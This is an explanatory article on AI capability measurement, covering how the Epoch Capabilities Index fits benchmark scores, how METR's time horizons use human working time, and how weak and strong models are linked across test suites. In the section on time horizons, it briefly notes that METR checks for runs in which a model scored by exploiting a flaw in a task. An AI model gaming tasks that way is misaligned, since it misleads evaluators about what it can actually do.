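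Averaging also makes the index depend on how benchmark makers divide their questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect give it double weight, even though no question or answer had changed. Suppose a model's score on benchmark A suggests a capability of 1, its score on B suggests 2, and the two count equally, so the estimate is about 1.5. If B is split into two halves that both suggest 2, the estimate rises to about 1.67. The Bayesian fit has the same weakness, and because it treats the scores on the two halves as separate evidence, splitting B would also make the estimate look more certain.

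Fitting individual questions instead of benchmark scores would solve this problem, because each question would count once, whichever benchmark it belongs to. Ho and colleagues cite several attempts from 2025, including *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* and *Lost in Benchmarks?*. Question-level datasets can also be much larger. Truong and Koyejo use Open LLM Leaderboard results with more than 90 million answers, whereas the Rosetta Stone fit uses 1,324 scores.

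Question-level data also let researchers find faulty questions, such as ones that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones. They also allow adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. In the two-parameter model, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. A question with a 50% chance of success gives about as much information as five questions of equal slope at 95%, so a test that skips the easy questions can be much shorter and cheaper to run.

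The main obstacle is that many benchmarks publish only averages, and Ho and colleagues preferred a wide range of benchmarks to detailed data on a few. Weighting every question equally would also create a new imbalance, because MMLU would supply over 300 times as many questions as the original FrontierMath Tier 4, which had 48. MMLU would then dominate a fit that assumed independent answers, at least where its questions are neither trivial nor impossible for a model. Counting each benchmark once is arbitrary, but it limits the influence of any one test.

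### Scores from many sources

An education agency gives every pupil in a grade the same test under the same rules, but Epoch combines its own test results with scores from benchmark makers, public leaderboards and AI developers. Epoch ran only a handful of the benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone data itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The other benchmarks generally did not use the same scaffold, or harness, for every model. A scaffold is the software around a model, and a better one can raise the score of an unchanged model.

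GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how large the effect can be. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, two such scores taken alone would imply capabilities 30 ECI points apart, more than the distance between the two reference models.

Ho and colleagues excluded the many scaffolds built specifically for SWE-bench Verified. When a model had several scores from different settings, they kept the highest. This slightly favors models that people have tested often, since each extra attempt is another chance at a high score.

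Epoch AI repeats the benchmarks it runs itself to reduce random variation. For example, it runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its results still sometimes differ from those of other testers. It attributes the differences to settings, but can't easily identify which ones because other testers often don't publish the instructions they gave the model.

Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges this and relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to counter it, both of which report results whether they are good or bad.

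Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such selection, or of training aimed at particular tests. Among benchmarks from 2024 and later, they compared 9 on which at least one major developer had published a score with 10 on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, slightly less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave a difference of that size, so the result was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

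### Why old scores move

A model's ECI score can change even if nobody has retested the model, because Epoch fits all the data jointly. A pupil's reported score, by contrast, normally stays the same when next year's pupils take the test.

New results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. In the example with models X, Y and Z, Z's estimated capability depended on the difficulty of benchmark B. If later results raised that difficulty from 2 to 2.2 and left the slope unchanged, Z's estimated capability would rise from 3 to 3.2, even with no new results for Z.

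New results can also change a model's ECI by shifting the estimates for the reference models. Suppose that before rescaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1, GPT-5 at 2 and a newer model at 3, which gives the newer model an ECI of 170. If new results raise GPT-5 to 2.1, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but the newer model falls to 166.4, although its own estimate before rescaling is still 3. A change in either reference model's estimate stretches or compresses the whole scale, and models far beyond 150 move the most.

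Epoch AI describes such shifts as slight and adds that it may revisit the reference values. A comparison of two models should use scores from the same version of the index, because an old news report and the current table may differ for reasons unrelated to either model.

### How well one number predicts scores

To check the fit, Ho and colleagues calculated each benchmark's R², the share of the variation in its scores that the formula's predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.71 means the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and 0.81 means about 9. Benchmarks with many scores have more influence on the fit, which may explain part of the difference.

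Those figures make the formula look somewhat more accurate than it is, because it was fitted to the same scores it was predicting. Ho and colleagues also ran a cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a tenth of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, equivalent to a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

An error of that size matters more for some comparisons than for others. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 1, the formula predicts 40% for GPT-4, 62% for o3 and 66% for GPT-5. A single score will usually be enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5, but not o3 from GPT-5. To separate models that close, the index must combine many scores, and the errors on different benchmarks must largely cancel out.

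Some errors follow a pattern, so they don't cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, where models work out the location of a photograph. A single number can't represent such specialities, because when all slopes are positive, as the Bayesian fit requires, a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for fields such as mathematics, mostly reusing the general index's difficulties and slopes.

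This limitation is more serious when the comparison includes people. According to the forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but hardly better than chance on tests like GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite. If the scale ranks people above such a model, the formula mispredicts scores on GPQA, and if it ranks them below, the formula mispredicts scores on ARC-AGI. The post therefore replaces the single capability with four, one for each group of skills.

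## How human working time serves as a difficulty scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on each task and uses their working time as the measure of the task's difficulty. An AI model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert working time, at which the model has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours.

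Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because they saw no good way to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They estimated GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at 110 minutes.

### Timing people on the tasks

The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single steps of at most 30 seconds, which METR wrote to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

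| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, with custom code for graphics chips | 8 hours |

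METR contracted professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to finish each task as quickly as possible. For the first suite, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. To calculate it, METR averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back into minutes. This gives one very slow attempt less influence than it would have in an ordinary average. If three people take 30, 60 and 480 minutes, the geometric mean is 95 minutes, while the ordinary average is 190.

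This average excludes failed attempts, which were common on the longer tasks. Of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. If half the people who try a task finish in an hour and the other half give up after three hours, METR would record a length of one hour, although many professionals would need much longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

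For some tasks METR has no usable human times, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates how long the task would take a human, sometimes after asking an expert. The first suite had 21 such tasks.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Each AI model attempts the tasks inside a scaffold that gives it tools, generally with the same instructions that people received. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more recent figure of six. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, an attempt counts as a success when it reaches a threshold based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also checks for runs in which a model got its score by exploiting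 a flaw in the task.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the AI model, whereas in a school test it belongs to the item.

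In a simple case, two success rates are enough to find h and β. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 25% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its log-odds are 1.1 and −1.1, and the straight line between these values crosses zero, a 50% chance of success, at the halfway point. On a logarithmic scale, halfway between 30 minutes and eight hours is two hours, which is four times the shorter length and a quarter of the longer one, so h is two hours. The log-odds fall by 2.2 while ln t rises by ln 16, or 2.77, so β is about 0.79.

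The 80% horizon follows from these two numbers. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With h at 120 minutes and β at 0.79, the result is about 21 minutes. The same curve predicts success at any other length.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 90% |
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 75% |
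| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 32 hours | 10% |

Real tasks vary in length, and no curve passes through all the results, so the fit uses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. This reduces, but does not remove, the kind of double counting that occurs in Epoch's index when someone splits a benchmark in two.

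Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. When slopes differ, the ranking of two models can depend on the chosen success rate. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.9, and model B has a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.5. B ranks higher at a 50% success rate, but A ranks higher at 80%, where its horizon is 26 minutes and B's is 11.

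In a March 2026 research note, METR found that giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen task families better than giving each model its own. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, similarly found that a common slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With a common slope, as in the Rasch model, the AI model with the longer time horizon at 50% success also has the longer time horizon at every other success rate.

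### What an outside measure of difficulty requires

METR's original method takes task difficulty from human working time, so it can fit each AI model's curve separately. Adding a new model's results doesn't change the horizons of older models, as it can in Epoch's joint fit. The method also doesn't need common models to link different sets of tasks. The horizons of GPT-2 and o3 could still be compared if GPT-2 had taken only tasks that take people under a minute and o3 only tasks that take them over an hour, as long as human time meant the same thing for both sets.

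Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off between the two approaches. METR's approach gives a result in hours and minutes, which is easier to interpret than an ECI of 150. Epoch's can combine many more benchmarks because it does not need human times. Timing people is expensive, and the cost rises with the length of the tasks.

The method also needs an assumption that the ECI does not, which is that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models too. This was broadly true in the first suite, where Kwa and colleagues found an R² of about 0.8 between the average success rate of all their models and the logarithm of human time. But there are clear exceptions. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that simple spatial reasoning is hard for AI, and that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people extremely long. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relation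 between human time and difficulty for AI is uneven along the scale.

Tasks of similar length still vary widely in how difficult they are for GPT-5. METR at first estimated the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time measured difficulty for AI perfectly, GPT-5 would have succeeded on roughly half of its attempts at each of these tasks.

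This variation affects how to read the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues took the gap as a sign that models cannot reliably do tasks of moderate length, but it can also arise when a model is perfectly consistent on each task and human time is a poor guide to which tasks it can do. The GPT-5 results suggest that both causes contribute. A model may therefore be much more or much less reliable on a particular task than its horizon suggests.

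*BRIDGE* (2026) works in the opposite order. It first estimates difficulty from AI results, then converts it into human time, using tasks with known human times to calibrate the conversion. It can then predict human times for a new benchmark without timing anyone on it. However, estimating difficulty from AI results again requires overlap between benchmarks, and the conversion still depends on a steady relation between human time and difficulty for AI.

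### Whose working time

METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who already knows the code would usually be faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers.

AI performance on those changes was consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. For this kind of work, a two-hour horizon in contractor time would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. Because both figures describe the same AI model, a time horizon means little unless it is clear whose time it refers to.

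The choice of whose working time to use can also change the apparent speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose makers had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One possible reason is that the estimates understate how long a contractor would take, especially on the easier fixes. Halving every task's time would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged, but halving only the easy tasks' times would lower the horizons of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, making progress look faster.

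### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long people need for the tasks, not how long the model works. METR does not report the models' running times because these depend heavily on the setup. On tasks they complete, AI models are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would need several rounds of changes.

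A two-hour time horizon also does not mean that the model can do half of everything that takes a person two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored automatically. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge of earlier work and results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people the same time, although they improved at a similar rate on both kinds. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

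The author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the 80% horizon on real work, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. He put it at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. If the companies' data reflect the working time of employees who know their own projects, the difference between maintainers and contractors could account for a good part of this gap.

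A long task must also be more than a collection of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate greatly.

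### Time Horizon 1 and 1.1

Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. By early 2026, the strongest models were succeeding at most tasks in the first suite, now called Time Horizon 1 (TH1). In January 2026, METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty, and also changed the software that runs the tests.

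The new suite moved the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions.

| AI model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models had not changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small part to the new software. So a model's horizon depends a good deal on which tasks METR chose, though not on which other models took the test. Even for the first suite, the 94 minutes for o3 differs from the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues reported.

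Lower estimates for weak models and higher ones for strong models make growth look faster. The doubling time also depends on the starting year.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old horizons in both columns.

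TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had human times for only 5 of them, one fewer than before, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with an expert's estimate at 29%, compared with about 12% in the first suite. The scale therefore depends more on experts' estimates of how long people would need as the tasks get longer.

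Until March 3, 2026, the fit mistakenly included a penalty on large slopes, a form of regularization that made every curve a little too shallow. A very strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because so few very long tasks were left to test the model on. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

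### The update of November 2026

METR published its next version on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The appendices cover how task difficulty is estimated, diagnostic checks on the horizons, and another modelling method, MCI. The new suite, TH2, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The update also covers some open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models did much worse.

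According to Faisal, who cites the news site The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. The horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as they were for the longest tasks in TH1.1.

The new doubling time of about 110 days is much shorter than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues reported for 2019 to 2025. But it falls between the TH1.1 estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it is consistent with the faster growth of recent years and is not by itself evidence of further acceleration.

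A rough calculation links the two suites. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best model in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, would have had a horizon of about 46 hours. That is close to a working week, but this is a weak check because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was lower, at 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in spring 2027.

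## Whether weak and strong models share enough tests

The distance between two grades on a vertical scale can depend heavily on which common items link them. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, showed this with mathematics results for grades 3 to 7 from Curriculum Associates' i-Ready Diagnostic test. They used the Rasch model to build three scales, linking the grades through items aligned with the lower grade, items aligned with the upper grade, or a mixture of both. Average growth from grade to grade was much larger with the upper-grade items than with the lower-grade items, and the mixture fell in between.

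An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a grade 3 and a grade 4 test share two items.

| Common item | Average third-grader's chance of success | Average fourth-grader's chance of success | Growth in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught in grade 3 | 50% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Taught in grade 4 | 12% | 31% | 1.2 |

A link through the first item puts the grades 0.5 units apart, a link through the second puts them 1.2 apart, and a link through both puts them 0.85 apart. If the Rasch model held, both items would give the same distance. The distances differ because fourth-graders have had lessons on the second item's material and third-graders have not, so the second distance reflects those lessons as well as general progress in mathematics.

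Student and colleagues also examined whether the common items worked the same way for pupils in different grades. Their exploratory results suggest that upper-grade items, which imply the most growth, are more likely to distort comparisons between grades. In the simulation by Briggs, ten common items were enough to recover the true gains, but each simulated item had the same difficulty for everyone.

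Florida tried to limit the problem when it built vertical scales for grades 3 to 10 in 2001. The state placed items from adjacent grades in slots that it normally used to try out new questions (Hoffman, Wise and Thacker, 2001, *Technical Report on Vertical Scaling for Reading and Mathematics*). Each grade had three special test forms with items from the grade below and two with items from the grade above. The state borrowed fewer items from the grade above, and chose relatively easy ones, because an item that almost no one passes is useless for linking grades. As a rule of thumb, Hoffman and colleagues considered items with a pass rate below 20% or above 90% to have little value for scaling.

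### Links through common models

People tend to write a harder benchmark once the best models have nearly mastered the existing ones. As a result, the models that link an old benchmark to a new one in an AI index often score near the top of the old one and near the bottom of the new one. Florida's rule of thumb would reject many of these extreme scores, but Epoch AI keeps them for any model that also has enough mid-range scores.

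Extreme scores make a link between two tests fragile. Suppose the old test has difficulty 0, both tests have a slope of 1, and a model that took both scored 95% on the old test and 10% on the new one. The model's log-odds on the old test, and therefore its capability, are 2.94. Its log-odds on the new test are −2.20, so the new test's difficulty is 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14.

Now suppose that 3% of the old test's questions are faulty and no model can get them right. The common model, which scored 95%, has then solved 95 of every 97 sound questions, or 97.9%. Its corrected log-odds are 3.86, so its estimated capability rises by 0.92, and the new test's estimated difficulty rises by the same amount, to 6.06. Every model that took only the new test also moves up by 0.92, although nothing about the new test or those models has changed. If the common model had scored 50% on the old test, the same correction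 would have raised these estimates by only 0.06.

The problem gets worse when the new test's slope is also unknown, because the estimate then depends on the difference between two common models.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Common model V | 95% | 3% |
| Common model W | 97% | 6% |

These scores give the new test a slope of 1.4 and a difficulty of 5.5. If W had scored 96% on the old test instead of 97%, the slope would have been 3.1 and the difficulty 4.1. A drop of one percentage point on the easy test therefore lowers the hard test's estimated difficulty by 1.4 units. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, whose reference benchmark also has a slope of 1, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only about one unit apart.

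Actual indices are more robust than this. They fit many models at once, and their penalties or priors discourage extreme values. They also include benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, which connect easy and hard benchmarks as grade 4 connects grades 3 and 5. A model that scores 70% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a medium one links those two well, and a stronger model can do the same for the medium benchmark and a hard one. Having enough models at each step matters most.

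### Overlap in the Rosetta Stone data

Ho and colleagues charted how many models each pair of their 38 benchmarks had in common. There are 703 pairs, and the size of the dataset implies an average of at least six common models per pair. That average is modest, and the common models are probably spread unevenly. The benchmarks Epoch AI runs itself share many models, which leaves fewer for the other pairs. Benchmarks released years apart probably overlap least, since testers have little reason to run a 2025 model on a 2018 test that it will almost certainly ace.

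Some benchmarks have weak connections for other reasons. CommonSenseQA 2.0, a test of everyday knowledge, has few scores. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, has more, but most are low. The connection between internal and public results is also sparse in Anthropic's internal adaptation of Epoch AI's index, so its scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

To see how much overlap mattered, Ho and colleagues relaxed their rule that a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks. The estimated capabilities stayed similar overall, but more models came out much stronger or weaker than expected. So a model with few scores often gets a poor estimate but doesn't make the estimates for other models much worse.

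This is only weak evidence that the old and new benchmarks are well linked. A model with three scores connects three pairs of benchmarks, while one with seven scores, about the average in the dataset, connects 21, so adding models with few scores barely changes the links. A harder test would be to remove the models that connect the oldest benchmarks to the newest and see how far the two ends of the scale move.

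### The sparse years before 2023

The data are thinnest for the years before 2023. Ho and colleagues had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023, with about 100 benchmark scores, and left them out of their main analysis of trends. They reported that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When they included the early data, the rate fell to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46). Over three years, this difference adds up to about 0.4 units, more than the gap between o1 and GPT-5.

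The early data hardly changed the estimates for later models, as the table shows. GPT-3 here is text-davinci-001, a version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Capability, main analysis | Capability with early data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | Left out | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 2.61 |

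The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shrank by only about 6%, while the yearly rate fell by almost a quarter. So most of the drop in the rate must come from slow growth in the early years, not from lower estimates of recent progress.

That slow growth may be partly real. Even without the early data, Ho and colleagues found a rate of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. They note that METR's time horizons, which come from a different method, also seemed to grow faster from 2024. But weak links could produce the same pattern. If faulty questions hold down later models' scores on the old benchmarks, as in the example above, those models will look too close to the early ones, and early growth will look too slow. With so few early scores, it is hard to tell how much of the slow growth is real.

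The same uncertainty affects comparisons between the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With the early data included, the first is 0.61 units and the second is 0.99, about 1.6 times as large. Yet many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. Ho and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI and others released many notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users saw the improvement in smaller steps. But they warn that their estimates for early models such as GPT-3 are especially unreliable because the data are sparse.

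For the two steps to be equal, GPT-3's true capability would have to be 0.63 instead of 1.01. On WinoGrande, that would lower its predicted score from 73% to 65%. This 8-percentage-point difference is slightly less than the formula's typical error in predicting a single score, so one or two unusual results could account for it. Several independent scores would make such a large error less likely, but errors on similar early benchmarks may well be in the same direction.

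The choice of versions also makes the second step look larger relative to the first. The original GPT-3 of 2020 would probably have scored lower than text-davinci-001, which would make the first step larger. GPT-5 was run at its highest reasoning setting, where it works through a problem at length before answering, and GPT-4 had no such setting. The relative size of the two steps is therefore weak evidence about whether progress sped up, though the order of the three models is hardly in doubt.

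### How METR's long series joins two suites

Time horizons don't strictly need models that were run on both sets of tasks, but such models can show whether the two sets give the same results. For TH1.1, METR ran 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the first suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

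The two suites give somewhat different results for the models tested on both. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times (4.7 doublings) as long as that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the first suite, but 61 times (5.9 doublings) as long on TH1.1. If all horizons had changed by the same percentage, METR could have corrected them with a single linking constant, as in the school example with three common items. But weak models' horizons fell and strong models' horizons rose, so the correction would also have to stretch the scale.

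METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends. The shape of the scale may also have contributed. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks. In that range, a small change in success rates can change a model's horizon a lot, and both versions of GPT-4 had horizons in that range.

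METR's series from 2019 onward uses old, unadjusted horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then switches to the new suite at GPT-4. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% on the new suite while GPT-3.5's was left unchanged, so the measured gap between them shrank by about 0.6 doublings, or four months of progress at the long-run rate.

An error at the seam affects the overall trend much less. Time horizons grow from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 13 doublings, so an error of 0.6 doublings is about 5% of the total. This is consistent with the nearly identical doubling times since 2019, although the combined series fits a straight line slightly less well.

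Even within the first suite, weak and strong models share few informative tasks. Tasks of a few seconds separate GPT-2 from GPT-3, while tasks of several hours separate recent models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, tested whether the trend depended on the very short tasks. Without them, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. On TH1.1, by contrast, the doubling time since 2023 is a third shorter than the one since 2019. That could reflect the new tasks, faster progress or both, so the earlier agreement supports the long trend less strongly than it first appeared to.

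Extending any series from TH1.1 to TH2, the suite Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, requires another link between suites. METR had already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Models strong enough to finish TH2's longest tasks are therefore likely to succeed at almost everything in TH1.1, and models with middling results on TH1.1 are likely to fail most of those long tasks. The most useful models for linking the two suites are those that pass some tasks and fail others in both.

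Models that ran on both suites are especially valuable because most of TH2's human times are estimates. If experts had overestimated the length of every TH2 task by a factor of two, all horizons on that suite would be twice as long as they should be. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, this would look like 3.6 months of extra progress. Comparing these models' results on the two suites could reveal the mismatch, which would not show up in results from TH2 alone.

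### Running old models on new tests

Researchers can strengthen a weak link between old and new models years later by running a stored model on a new test. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on its new tasks shortly before the two models became unavailable. It used its old testing software for these runs.

Anyone can still download GPT-2, but testers can use GPT-3 again only if OpenAI restores access. A tester who expects to need a closed model as a link therefore has to run it on new benchmarks while it is still available, or persuade the developer to restore it.

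The testing software also needs to stay the same, or at least its effect has to be known. On the first suite's tasks, METR estimated GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. Both estimates have wide intervals, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 both did better with the old software by more than chance would explain. The other three models compared showed no clear difference.

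Cost also limits how many old models can be rerun. With six attempts at each of TH1.1's 228 tasks, one model needs 1,368 runs, and the 19 models that METR left out would have needed about 26,000. METR warns that it may skip even some new releases because its capacity is limited. Multiple-choice benchmarks are far cheaper to run, so rerunning old models is more practical for an index like Epoch's than for time horizons.

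Some old models also can't take a new test in any meaningful way. GPT-2 can process about 1,000 tokens at a time (roughly 750 words), which may be less than the instructions and program output in one software task. It was trained only to continue a text, so it may not answer in the required form even when it has some of the relevant knowledge. A tester can shorten the task, add worked examples or write a special scaffold, but the old model then isn't taking the same test as the new ones.

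Running new models on old tests avoids most of these technical problems. The models are available, and the tests are short and seldom require tool use. However, strong new models will score close to the maximum, where a few faulty questions have a large effect. They may also have seen the old questions, or many similar ones, in training. If such training raises a common model's score on the old test from 90% to 95%, its estimated capability rises by 0.75 units on a test with a slope of 1. The new test then looks 0.75 units harder than it is, and growth looks too fast. Faulty questions have the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

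Small recent models may often be the best choice. A small model from 2026 can handle long texts and use tools, but it may still miss a fair share of an older benchmark's questions while answering some of a newer one's. Testers could choose several such models to fill a gap between benchmarks, much as Florida chose easier items from the grade above. However, a member of Epoch AI explained in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that the group tends to give priority to the most capable models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

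Small recent models have their own bias, since developers may have trained them on the kinds of question that old benchmarks contain. Researchers could measure its effect by copying the design of Student and colleagues, linking the same two benchmarks once through old models and once through small recent ones, then comparing the distances between them. A difference of half a unit would equal almost a year of progress at Ho and colleagues' main rate.

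## Floors, guessing and ceilings

A score of zero on a hard test gives only an upper limit on a model's ability. A model that fails all 48 problems of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 could still have a true success rate as high as 6%, since a model with a 6% chance on each problem would fail all of them about one time in twenty. The true rate could also be 0.1% or less. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rates of 6% and 0.1% are more than four units of capability apart, about four times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues.

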